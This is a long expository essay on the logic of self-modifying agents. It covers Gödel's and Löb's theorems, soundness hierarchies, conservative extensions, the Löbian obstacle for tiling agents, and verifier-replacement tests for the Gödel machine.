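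Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 3* calls PA + ¬Con(PA) the "self-hating theory" and imagines a dialogue with the theory about X, the number that supposedly codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. The theory proves that X is greater than 10^500,000, and it proves the same for any other number one names. But it never gives X as an ordinary numeral, so nobody can decode X and inspect the proof.

Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, explains that M contains one element that counts in M as a code for a finite list of PA's axioms, and another that counts in M as a code for a derivation of a contradiction from them. PA proves the consistency of each part of itself whose induction axioms have at most a fixed number of quantifier alternations. These consistency statements are true in M, so the supposed derivation must use an induction axiom with a non-standard number of quantifiers,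 which no real axiom of PA has.

The theory thus proves, for each number separately, that it does not code a contradiction, and it also proves that some number does code one. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the separate statements.

### A lamp that stays dark

Suppose an agent wants a lamp to be on at some time, no matter when. It takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves this. It could use an ordinary switch, or it could wire the lamp to a program that checks the numbers 0, 1, 2, … in turn and switches the lamp on if it finds one that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The wiring is slightly cheaper.

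Suppose the agent hands over to a successor that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA). The successor has a short proof that the wiring works. By its extra axiom, some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The program reaches every number after finitely many steps, so it eventually turns the lamp on. The successor chooses this wiring because it is cheaper. But if PA is consistent, the program searches forever and the lamp stays dark.

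No number of failed checks can refute the successor. After a billion checks have found no contradiction, the successor can prove that none of the first billion numbers codes one. This is compatible with its axioms, and the successor still proves that the lamp will come on later.

The successor would do better if the goal had a deadline, such as turning the lamp on within the program's first billion checks. Whether the program does so can be settled by a finite calculation, which even Q can carry out. The successor's theory contains Q, so it proves the correct answer, and since it is consistent, it does not also prove the wrong one. The successor would therefore prove that the wiring fails, and would use the switch.

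### What consistency guarantees

Consistency also guarantees the truth of some claims that have no time limit. If a consistent theory T contains Q, every Π1 sentence that T proves is true.

To see why, suppose T proves a false Π1 sentence π. Then ¬π is a true Σ1 sentence, and Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, as the Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness* shows. So T proves both π and ¬π, which is impossible if T is consistent.

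Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, a false sentence that is trivially Π1. So a theory is consistent exactly when every Π1 sentence it proves is true.

A claim that a program never does something is Π1 if a mechanical check can tell whether the program has done it within any given number of steps. "This controller never opens both valves" is an example. If a consistent theory proves such a claim, the claim is true, even if some of the theory's axioms are false. "This program eventually turns the lamp on" is Σ1, and a consistent theory may prove it even though the program never turns the lamp on.

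Goldbach's conjecture is also Π1. Smith (2009) points out that if a theory containing Q does not prove the negation of the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. Showing that the conjecture is consistent with PA would therefore prove it. A proof of the conjecture in PA + ¬Con(PA) would also establish it for anyone who accepts that PA is consistent, although the added axiom ¬Con(PA) would then be false.

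### The ladder from consistency to soundness

We can trust a proof in T that the lamp will come on only if T is Σ1-sound, meaning that every Σ1 sentence T proves is true. If PA is consistent, PA + ¬Con(PA) is not Σ1-sound. As Koskensilta (2006) notes in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, the claim that PA does not prove its own inconsistency also rests on Σ1-soundness.

Further rungs cover more complicated sentences. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", followed by a mechanical check. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y …", followed by the same kind of check. Each further level adds another alternation between "for every" and "there is". Łełyk and Walsh (2025) note in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that Σn-soundness is equivalent to Πn+1-soundness, so each rung covers both Σn and Πn+1 sentences.

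| Property of T | Sentences that are true if T proves them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1 | The controller never opens both valves. |
| Σ1-soundness | also Σ1 and Π2 | The lamp is on at some time. The server eventually answers every request. |
| Σ2-soundness | also Σ2 and Π3 | After some point the server never crashes again. |
| Soundness | every sentence of arithmetic | All of the above, and claims with any number of alternations. |

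The equivalence is easy to check for the second rung. Suppose T is Σ1-sound and proves that the server eventually answers every request. Then for each number n, T proves that the server eventually answers request n. Each of these sentences is Σ1 and therefore true, so the server does eventually answer every request. Conversely, Π2-soundness implies Σ1-soundness because any Σ1 sentence becomes Π2 when an unused "for every x" is added in front of it.

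Each rung demands more than the one below. The lamp example separates the first two. To separate the second from the third, assume that PA is Σ1-sound, and let U be PA with the false axiom that PA proves some false Σ1 sentence. This axiom is Σ2, so U is not Σ2-sound. But U is Σ1-sound:

1. Suppose U proves a false Σ1 sentence σ. Then PA + ¬σ proves that PA is Σ1-sound.
2. PA + ¬σ can then prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, PA would prove σ. By Σ1-soundness σ would be true, which contradicts ¬σ.
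3. By Gödel's theorem, PA + ¬σ is inconsistent, so PA does prove σ.
4. But σ is a false Σ1 sentence, and PA was assumed to be Σ1-sound.

So an agent using U would get the lamp right, but it could wrongly prove that some server eventually stops crashing.

At the top of the ladder is the soundness schema, which contains the statement

Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ

for every sentence φ. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives Con(T), since 0 = 1 is false. Taking only Σ1 sentences gives a schema for Σ1-soundness. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) uses a uniform version of the Σ1 schema, in which φ may contain a variable and one statement covers all its values.

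For each fixed n, a single arithmetical sentence can express that T is sound for Σn sentences, because arithmetic can define truth for those sentences. Łełyk and Walsh note that expressing full soundness in a single sentence would require an additional truth predicate. Without one, it takes infinitely many arithmetical sentences.

The 2013 paper *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* considers an agent that gives a second agent general permission to act. According to the paper, the first agent must affirm the correctness of every judgement the second might make about its actions. If those judgements include claims such as "the lamp comes on eventually", consistency does not guarantee that they are correct.

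A proof that a theory is sound also needs to come from a theory that one can trust. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce a result of Albert Visser, who constructed an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the full uniform soundness schema for the next. None of these theories is Σ1-sound, and some of the soundness statements they prove are false. Some designs for self-modifying agents also use theories that are consistent but false. Visser's construction cannot be carried out with Σ2-sound theories, because no program can list an infinite sequence of them in which each proves that the next is Σ2-sound.

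### Conservative extensions

Conservative extensions can give an agent a relative guarantee that preserves truth as well as consistency. A theory T′ is a conservative extension of T for a given kind of sentence if it contains T and proves no sentence of that kind that T does not already prove. If all the sentences of that kind that T proves are true, then so are all those that T′ proves. If T′ is conservative over T for all arithmetical sentences, the two theories prove the same arithmetical sentences and so are equally sound in arithmetic. T′ is then also consistent if T is, since T′ can prove 0 = 1 only if T does.

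The kind of sentence matters a lot. PA + ¬Con(PA) is a conservative extension of PA for Π1 sentences:

1. Suppose PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a Π1 sentence π. Then PA + ¬π proves Con(PA).
2. Since ¬π is Σ1, PA + ¬π also proves that PA proves ¬π.
3. Adding a theorem to a consistent theory leaves it consistent. So PA + ¬π proves the consistency of PA + ¬π.
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA + ¬π is inconsistent, which means that PA proves π.

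So PA already proves every "never" claim that a successor could prove with this false axiom. If PA + ¬Con(PA) proves Goldbach's conjecture, for example, then PA proves it too. But if PA is Σ1-sound, the extension also proves some Σ1 sentences that PA does not, and the lamp stays dark because of one of them.

### Why the continuum hypothesis does not affect arithmetic

Although ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH contradict each other, both are conservative extensions of ZF for all arithmetical sentences.

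For ZFC + CH, the proof uses L, Gödel's collection of constructible sets:

1. Suppose ZFC + CH proves an arithmetical sentence φ.
2. By Gödel's interpretation of ZFC + CH in ZF, ZF then proves that φ holds in L.
3. L contains the same whole numbers as the full universe, with the same addition and multiplication. The quantifiers in φ range only over whole numbers. So ZF proves that φ holds in L exactly when φ is true.
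4. Therefore ZF proves φ.

Solovay (2013), in *Eliminating AC*, applies this argument to the axiom of choice in three short sentences. Enayat (2015), in *On the arithmetical conservativity of ZFC + GCH over ZF*, calls the result routine by modern standards. The result also covers the generalised continuum hypothesis (GCH), which extends CH to larger infinite sets. Enayat associates the observation with Georg Kreisel, while Kennedy (2008), in *Eliminability of AC*, thinks Gödel must have made it already, because it is so straightforward once one has L.

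The proof for ZFC + ¬CH uses Cohen's method of forcing, which extends a universe of sets by adding new sets. Cohen added so many new sets of whole numbers that CH failed. Forcing adds no new whole numbers, so ZFC proves that an arithmetical sentence has the same truth value before and after forcing, as *The Modal Logic of Provability and Forcing* (2023) explains. If ZFC + ¬CH proves an arithmetical sentence φ, then ZFC proves that φ holds in Cohen's extension, and so it proves φ itself. The argument with L then removes the need for the axiom of choice, so ZF also proves φ.

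*Arithmetical Complexity and Absoluteness of Rigidity Phenomena for Ulam Sequences* (2025) applies this to Ulam sequences. Such a sequence starts with two numbers, and each later term is the smallest number above the previous term that is the sum of two different earlier terms in exactly one way. Starting from 1 and 2, the sequence continues 3, 4, 6, 8, 11. The claim that an Ulam sequence has a particular density among the whole numbers is Π3, so forcing cannot change its truth value.

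A reasoner who accepts only ZF may therefore use either CH or ¬CH to prove a claim about whole numbers. The reasoner may even prove one arithmetical lemma from CH and another from ¬CH, then use both in the same proof. ZF proves both lemmas, so they cannot contradict each other unless ZF is inconsistent. But combining ZF + CH with ZF + ¬CH would give a contradiction at once.

This protection extends somewhat beyond arithmetic, but not to every claim about sets of whole numbers. ZFC + ¬CH proves the sentence "some set of whole numbers is not constructible", because CH would hold if every set of whole numbers were constructible. ZFC does not prove this sentence if ZFC is consistent, because the sentence is false in L. The sentence is Σ¹₃ in the usual classification of sentences that quantify over sets of whole numbers. *Terminal Absoluteness of Collapse Forcings* (2025) notes that even the simplest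 non-trivial kind of forcing can change the truth value of such a sentence.

CH itself is safer in this respect. Enayat reports that if ZFC + GCH proves a claim about whole numbers and sets of them, then ZF with a weak form of choice proves it too. Platek's *Eliminating the continuum hypothesis* (1969) showed how to remove GCH, wholly or partly, from proofs of a wider range of statements.

### What a conditional proof gives a reasoner

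Most conditional consistency proofs do not come with a proof of conservativity. To see what they establish without one, suppose a reasoner uses a system S that contains PRA, and PRA proves Con(S) → Con(T), where T contains Q. Let π be any Π1 sentence.

1. PRA proves ¬π → Prov_T(⌜¬π⌝), because T can verify any counterexample to π by computation.
2. If T proves both π and ¬π, it is inconsistent. So PRA proves Con(T) → (Prov_T(⌜π⌝) → π).
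3. With the conditional consistency proof, PRA obtains Con(S) → (Prov_T(⌜π⌝) → π).

Step 2 proves the Π1 guarantee inside PRA. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that a theory far weaker than PRA proves that Con(T) is equivalent to the soundness schema for a class of Π1 sentences whose instances are computationally simple to check.

If T actually proves π, the reasoner can check that proof line by line and conclude

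Con(S) → π.

The conditional proof lets the reasoner derive each Π1 theorem π of T from the premise that S is consistent. If S is consistent, it cannot prove that premise, so the reasoner cannot in general assert π outright. The proof gives no comparable assurance about T's Σ1 theorems or those higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

A sentence R that J. Barkley Rosser constructed in 1936 illustrates both the gain and the risk. R is equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R in S there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code. R is Π1, and if S is consistent, S proves neither R nor ¬R. Rosser's argument works in PRA, so PRA proves that if S is consistent, S + R and S + ¬R are each consistent too. An agent that accepted successors on conditional proofs alone could accept either system.

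But if S is consistent, R is true, because R is a claim about all proofs of R and there are none. The successor that uses S + R has gained a true Π1 theorem, and the reasoner in S can prove Con(S) → R. The successor that uses S + ¬R has gained a false Σ1 theorem, and would wire a lamp to a search for a counterexample to R. CH and its negation cannot lead to this kind of disagreement, because adding either to ZF proves no new arithmetical sentences.

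A reasoner who acts on the Π1 theorems of S already depends on S being consistent, so the unproved premise Con(S) is less of an extra assumption than it may seem.

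## What must an agent prove before it hands over to a successor?

A mathematician who works in S can rely on Con(S) without proving it, but a program that is allowed to act only on complete proofs in S cannot. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked what such a program would have to prove before replacing itself. The title compares a series of agents, each building another of much the same design, to a repeating pattern of tiles.

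### The rule for acting

The parent agent has a goal G, a list of possible actions and a formal system S. Let W(b) be the sentence "if an agent takes action b, then G comes about." The parent takes b only after it finds a proof of W(b) in S. Building a successor is also an action, so the parent must first prove in S that doing so brings about G.

Suppose G is the statement that a lamp is on at some time. Each possible action b is a way of wiring the lamp to a program, and W(b) states that this program eventually switches the lamp on. The successor follows the same rule as the parent, but with a system T in place of S. If the successor finds no proof within an hour, it uses an ordinary switch, which the parent has already proved to work.

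The parent can't simply predict which wiring the successor will pick. If it could, it might as well install that wiring itself. The point of a successor is that it may find proofs the parent has not found, so the parent's argument must hold whatever the successor does:

1. If the successor picks a wiring b, it has found a proof of W(b) in T. The parent can establish this by inspecting the successor's code.
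2. If T proves W(b), then W(b) is true. In symbols, Prov_T(⌜W(b)⌝) → W(b).
3. By lines 1 and 2, any wiring the successor picks will switch the lamp on.
4. If the successor picks no wiring, it uses the ordinary switch, and the lamp comes on as well.
5. So building the successor brings about G.

Every line except the second needs only elementary logic and facts about the code. Line 2 is the soundness schema for T, restricted to sentences of the form W(b), and the parent must prove it in S. If the number of possible wirings is unlimited, the parent must prove the uniform version, in which one statement covers every b.

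Line 2 requires more soundness for some goals than for others. The parent needs only Con(T) for "the controller never opens both valves", but it needs Σ1-soundness for the lamp. If S can prove that at least one action fails, the parent always needs at least Con(T). For example, S can prove that cutting the lamp's cable fails. An inconsistent T would prove that cutting the cable works, so line 2 for this action implies that T is consistent.

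*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version in which the agent compares expected utilities. The agent has a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and a "suggester", a clever component that the designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent must prove that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own, and that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's fallback. The second proof again needs the soundness schema for the successor's system.

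### A parent in ZF with a successor in PA

The argument goes through when the parent uses ZF and the successor uses PA. The set-theoretic proof of Con(PA) does not need the axiom of choice, and on the way it shows that every theorem of PA is true in ω. For each arithmetical sentence φ, ZF also proves that φ is true in ω if and only if φ, by applying the definition of truth one clause at a time. So ZF proves

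Prov_PA(⌜φ⌝) → φ

for every arithmetical φ, and the same reasoning gives the uniform version. This supplies line 2.

The parent can now approve the successor without knowing which wirings it will consider. One wiring might switch the lamp on when a program finds a prime number above a billion. PA proves that such a prime exists, so the successor may use this wiring. Another might switch the lamp on when a program finds an odd number divisible by 4. PA proves that no such number exists, and ZF proves that PA is consistent, so the parent knows that the successor will never find a proof that this wiring works.

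The same parent rejects a successor that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA) and would wire the lamp to a search for a contradiction in PA. ZF proves that the search never ends, so line 2 is false for this wiring, and ZF cannot prove line 2 if ZF is consistent. A conditional consistency proof does not distinguish this successor from one that uses PA. The rule for acting does, because it concerns what happens when the successor acts on its proofs.

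A parent that uses PA can also hand over, but only to a weaker successor. For each number n, PA proves the soundness schema for the part of itself whose induction axioms have at most n alternations of quantifiers. The parent can choose any n, but its successor is then limited to that n and can only prove the consistency of parts with fewer alternations.

### When parent and successor use the same system

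An agent that wants to run faster, or to move to another computer, would normally keep its formal system, S. Line 2 then becomes Prov_S(⌜W(b)⌝) → W(b), which S itself has to prove. If S is consistent, it cannot prove this for every action b. S already proves that cutting the cable fails. If it also proved line 2 for that action, it would prove that it has no proof that cutting the cable succeeds, which amounts to proving Con(S). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S would then be inconsistent.

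One might hope that the trouble is confined to actions that plainly fail. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that it isn't. For any system T of the kind Gödel's theorem covers, and any sentence φ, the theorem states:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true, but for any sentence S, PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S" only when it already proves S.

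The proof uses the three conditions on the provability predicate from which Gödel's theorem follows, and a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). The substitution that produced G, the sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, also produces L. We assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By condition 1, T proves □(L → (□L → φ)).
3. By condition 2, used twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
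4. By condition 3, T proves □L → □□L, and so it proves □L → □φ.
5. By the assumption, T proves □φ → φ, and so it proves □L → φ.
6. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves L.
7. By condition 1, T proves □L.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves φ.

Gödel's theorem also gives a shorter proof. If T proves □φ → φ, then T + ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ. T + ¬φ therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

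Applied to line 2, the theorem implies that if S proves Prov_S(⌜W(b)⌝) → W(b) for every action b, then S already proves W(b) for every action b. The parent can therefore complete the argument only where every action the successor could take achieves the goal, and there the parent has no reason to care whether the successor proves anything. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent would have to prove that every available action is at least as good as the new fallback, which makes the fallback the worst possible policy.

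If the successor sends the parent a proof of W(b), the parent can check it and use the same steps to prove W(b) in S. But before it can let the successor act unsupervised, the parent needs a general statement about proofs not yet found, and it lacks one.

### Two attempts to get round the theorem

A natural repair is to loosen the rule, so that an action is acceptable if it works or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable. In symbols, let A(b) be a sentence with

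A(b) ↔ (W(b) ∨ □A(b)).

Under this definition, S proves A(b) for every action b, including cutting the cable. S proves □A(b) → A(b) immediately from the definition, so by Löb's theorem it proves A(b). The problem is easy to miss because it seems that an action has to work at some point for the chain of proofs to start. Löb proved his theorem to answer Leon Henkin's question about whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and the theorem shows that it always is.

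The other obvious attempt is to add line 2 to the system as an axiom. One can construct a theory that extends ZFC and contains its own soundness schema, but by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions this would allow, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still be pressed eventually. It trusts its later self's proofs, so it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and that it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so it never presses the button.

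An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete this reasoning, so it presses the button. The failure of line 2, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle, therefore also prevents the agent from waiting forever. Any replacement for the schema must permit safe handovers without bringing this paradox back.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that being unable to prove its own consistency prevents Schmidhuber's Gödel machine not only from trusting new code but also from showing that its old code is worse. The machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving its code alone. If it leaves its code alone, it will keep acting on proofs in its present system, which it cannot prove consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the machine cannot rule out that its unchanged version would find a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy and adopt it. It therefore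 cannot prove that any particular rewrite would do strictly better.

### Why a conditional proof does not repair the argument

Suppose that PRA proves Con(S) → Con(T), and that the goal is for the controller never to open both valves. W(b) is then Π1, so the conditional proof gives the parent a qualified form of line 2:

Con(S) → (Prov_T(⌜W(b)⌝) → W(b)).

The remaining lines of the proof still depend on the premise Con(S), so S proves only that if S is consistent, then building the successor achieves the goal. The rule for acting requires a proof that building the successor achieves the goal, without that premise, and a consistent S cannot prove Con(S).

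The parent has shown that its successor is as reliable as itself, at least for "never" claims, but it has no proof of its own reliability. When T and S are the same system, the parent learns nothing, since Con(S) → Con(S) is trivial.

Relaxing the rule to let agents act on proofs of Con(S) → W(b) is the same as letting them use the system S + Con(S). A parent that follows the relaxed rule can approve a successor that follows the original rule in S. But if the successor also follows the relaxed rule, the parent has to show that S + Con(S) is consistent, and S + Con(S) cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent.

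The same thing happens if the extra assumption is an informal belief. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent should believe, from outside its logic L, that L is sound. It could then accept a proof in L from any source, including a subordinate with more computing power. According to one reply, however, the agent now has a new system L′, which includes the belief that L is sound but not the belief that L′ is sound. The proposal works for subordinates that use only L, but it doesn't help the agent build another agent with the same belief, because that agent would be using L′.

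### How trust runs out

A parent that completes the five lines has in effect proved Con(T). By Gödel's theorem, the rule therefore allows only successors whose systems have strictly lower consistency strength than the parent's. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* similarly notes that if AIs built their successors in the most obvious way, the strength of the proof system would tend to be "stepped down each time".

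An agent can prepare for this by starting with a stronger theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the uniform soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ has line 2 for T₆ as an axiom, so it can hand over to a successor that uses T₆, which can hand over to one that uses T₅. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and cannot use this argument again. These theories are fairly safe to use, since ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal proves every Tₙ consistent.

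The tower continues past the finite levels. T_ω contains the axioms of every Tₙ, T_{ω+1} adds the schema for T_ω, and so on through larger ordinals, with each limit level collecting everything below it. An agent at T_ω can choose any Tₙ for its successor but not T_ω itself, so it has to settle on a particular n, and then at most n further handovers remain. An agent at T_{ω+5} can make five handovers before it faces that choice. In general, an agent can approve only a successor at a lower level, because the higher levels contain its own system. The levels therefore form a decreasing sequence of ordinals, and every such sequence is finite.

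It is less clear how serious this is in practice. A short program can recognise the axioms of T_n even when n is a billion, so an agent could begin with a billion handovers available. But Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving one's code unchanged as a choice of successor. On that view, an agent that made a thousand decisions a second would use up a billion handovers in under twelve days. A larger starting number could delay this for as long as one liked, but it would still be odd that an agent needs a stronger system than its later self just to carry on as before.

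The ordinal argument applies only to towers of this kind. It does not apply to Visser's infinite sequence of theories, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give other constructions that avoid the descent.

### What mathematics the successor loses

A successor further down also proves fewer theorems. For example, a parent that moves from ZF to PA can no longer prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, a theorem Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944.

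To form a Goodstein sequence, write a number in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2. Replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3 this is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, so the term after that is 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41.

| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
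|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The terms grow for an extremely long time. The sequence does reach 0, but the number of steps it takes has about 121 million digits.

The last column shows why every such sequence must end. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the ordinals decrease at every step. They all lie below ε₀, so the proof needs only the principle that Gentzen used to prove Con(PA). ZF proves this principle and therefore Goodstein's theorem. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove the theorem if PA is consistent. PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0 for each particular starting number, such as 4, because a finite calculation verifies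 it.

Now suppose someone will type in a number, and the lamp must come on whatever the number is. One wiring runs the Goodstein sequence from that number and switches the lamp on when the sequence reaches 0. A parent that uses ZF can prove this works. If it hands over to a successor that uses PA, the successor will never approve the wiring, although it could approve it for any single number known in advance.

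One application of the uniform soundness schema for PA would restore Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove that for every number m, there is a proof in PA that the Goodstein sequence starting from m reaches 0. The schema then implies that every such sequence reaches 0. So in a tower built on PA instead of ZFC, an agent loses the theorem in the last step, from level 1 to level 0.

Other steps lose other theorems, and the tower over PA contains a great many. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) discusses Solomon Feferman's theorem that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable after enough rounds of adding the uniform schema to PA. This doesn't give an agent a level from which it could prove all of them, because the rounds run through infinite ordinals. The agent has to represent these ordinals by finite descriptions, and no program can tell in general which descriptions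 represent ordinals.

### What the model assumes about real agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built the model to isolate a difficulty, and they do not claim that it blocks AI. An actual AI could take some actions that it cannot prove will work, and its builders constantly rely on reasoning that they cannot prove sound.

Fallenstein and Soares call it unrealistic for an agent to reason about its environment in formal logic, which describes the physical world poorly. They still think it a reasonable place to start, because logic is well suited to source code, and an AI that wanted very high confidence in some property of its next version would probably use a formal proof. They also expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs. Their example is a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the obstacle, but still has the procrastination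 paradox in almost the same form.

The evidence on probabilistic agents is mixed, however. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents never have to prove that an action achieves their goals, so they can approve a successor without line 2.

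## Is it enough that the successor proves nothing new?

A parent that keeps its formal system S cannot prove in general that whatever its successor proves is true. But if the successor is only meant to be faster, it might be enough to show that it proves nothing S doesn't already prove, since the parent would have acted on any theorem of S anyway.

In the October 2004 mailing-list exchange about Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine, Wei Dai suggested that it was enough to show that the old and new provers have the same theorems. Yudkowsky wanted a proof that whatever the new verifier accepts is true. Ben Goertzel also thought Yudkowsky's demand was too strong, and proposed proving that if the new verifier accepts P, then either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted P.

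### Three tests for a new verifier

Let S be the system of the old verifier and T the system of the new one. The three proposals are then:

- **Yudkowsky:** Prov_T(⌜P⌝) → P, for every sentence P.
- **Wei Dai:** Prov_T(x) ↔ Prov_S(x), for every code x of a sentence.
- **Goertzel:** Prov_T(⌜P⌝) → (P ∨ Prov_S(⌜P⌝)), for every sentence P.

Half of Wei Dai's condition prevents the new verifier from accepting anything new. A proof of this half is an inclusion proof:

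∀x (Prov_T(x) → Prov_S(x)).

The other half ensures that no theorems are lost. Without it, a verifier that rejects every proof would pass.

Goertzel's test is a little more permissive. Suppose the new verifier accepts every theorem of S and the sentence Con(S), but draws no conclusions from Con(S). If Con(S) is false, then S proves everything, including Con(S). So S can prove that either Con(S) is true or S proves it, and the verifier passes. But if the verifier also accepts ordinary deductions from Con(S), its system is S + Con(S), and it fails. When P is 0 = 1, the test requires S to prove that S + Con(S) is consistent if S is, which S cannot do unless S + Con(S) is inconsistent.

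Löb's theorem does not rule out an inclusion proof. The theorem concerns proofs in S of □φ → φ, which says that if S proves φ, then φ is true. An inclusion proof shows only that if T proves φ, then S proves φ. When T and S are the same system, this implication is a truth of pure logic.

For a less trivial example, let T be S with one extra rule, which derives A → C from A → B and B → C. Suppose S has modus ponens and the usual axiom schemes for "if … then". Wherever a proof in T uses the new rule, one can put five lines in its place:

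1. (B → C) → (A → (B → C)), an axiom.
2. A → (B → C), by modus ponens from line 1 and B → C.
3. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)), an axiom.
4. (A → B) → (A → C), by modus ponens from lines 2 and 3.
5. A → C, by modus ponens from line 4 and A → B.

Induction on the number of lines shows that every proof in T can be converted into a proof in S of the same theorem. PRA can prove this without assuming that S is consistent.

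### What an inclusion proof guarantees

If every theorem of T is a theorem of S, then T is consistent if S is, and the same holds for every stronger form of soundness. A proof of inclusion therefore gives a better guarantee than a conditional consistency proof, which would let a parent that uses PA move to PA + ¬Con(PA).

If PA is Σ1-sound, a parent that uses PA cannot prove that PA + ¬Con(PA) passes the inclusion test. The added axiom is a theorem of the larger theory, so PA would have to prove the false Σ1 sentence "PA proves ¬Con(PA)". The test excludes PA + Con(PA) for the same reason, even though its added axiom is true.

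The reliability of the inclusion test also depends on the parent's own system. Suppose the parent uses PA + ¬Con(PA). It can prove that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that its own system, which contains PA, proves every sentence, so every successor passes the test. The parent's system may well be consistent, but a consistent system can prove false Π2 sentences, and the inclusion sentence is Π2.

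A stricter form of the test avoids this problem. The successor's designer supplies a program f that translates proofs in T into proofs in S, as in the five-line example, and the parent proves

∀p ∀x (Prf_T(p, x) → Prf_S(f(p), x)).

If PRA can define f, this sentence is Π1, since a calculation checks each case. A consistent parent whose system contains PRA proves a Π1 sentence only if it is true. So if the translator is explicit, the parent's consistency is enough to ensure that any inclusion it proves this way is true.

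### Why a faster verifier may not be an improvement

The Gödel machine looks for a proof that a rewrite has higher utility than leaving the code alone, not for an inclusion proof. Yudkowsky replied to Wei Dai that equal output at greater speed doesn't establish this. In his example, the machine's initial program repeatedly presses a button that gives someone a nasty electric shock, so doubling the program's speed doubles the number of shocks. To prove that a faster version is better, the machine must establish that what it does is worth doing. If the part that approves rewrites cannot prove that it works, someone has to add this as an assumption, which Gödel's and Löb's theorems make difficult.

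Schmidhuber was more optimistic. He thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are, because the machine only has to determine which of two utilities is higher. The proof may be easy where more searching can only help, but the machine also has to prove that it is in such a situation.

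Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine, which accepts a rewrite if it provably makes things no worse. This helps in a narrow class of cases. Suppose a rewrite of the verifier saves memory that the machine has no other use for, and leaves every output and its timing unchanged. Keeping the old verifier and switching to the new one then have equal utility, and the machine can prove this without knowing whether its theorems are true. The comparison no longer helps when the choice is whether to build a second copy of the machine elsewhere. The alternative is no second copy, so the machine must show that the second copy's actions would do good.

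Schmidhuber's main theorem about the design is that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find another. The utility of waiting already accounts for every rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine doesn't need to compare the present rewrite with each of them separately. The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove.

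Consistency is nearly enough if a program can compute both expected utilities to any desired accuracy. "Switching is at least as good as waiting" is then Π1, because if it were false, an accurate enough calculation would show it. "Switching is strictly better" is Σ1, so a consistent system might prove it even when it is false. But the system would then also prove the Π1 claim, which must be true because the system is consistent. At worst, the machine makes a rewrite that is exactly as good as waiting. This argument doesn't cover goals like having the lamp on at some time, no matter when, since no program can compute the utility of every possible wiring.

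### A separate test for the verifier

Yudkowsky considered rescuing the design by using two criteria. The machine would rewrite most of its code when it could prove that this raised expected utility, assuming that the verifier accepts only correct theorems. He was not sure that this assumption would be acceptable. The criterion for rewriting the verifier would not involve utility. The machine would have to prove that the old verifier accepts every proof the new one accepts.

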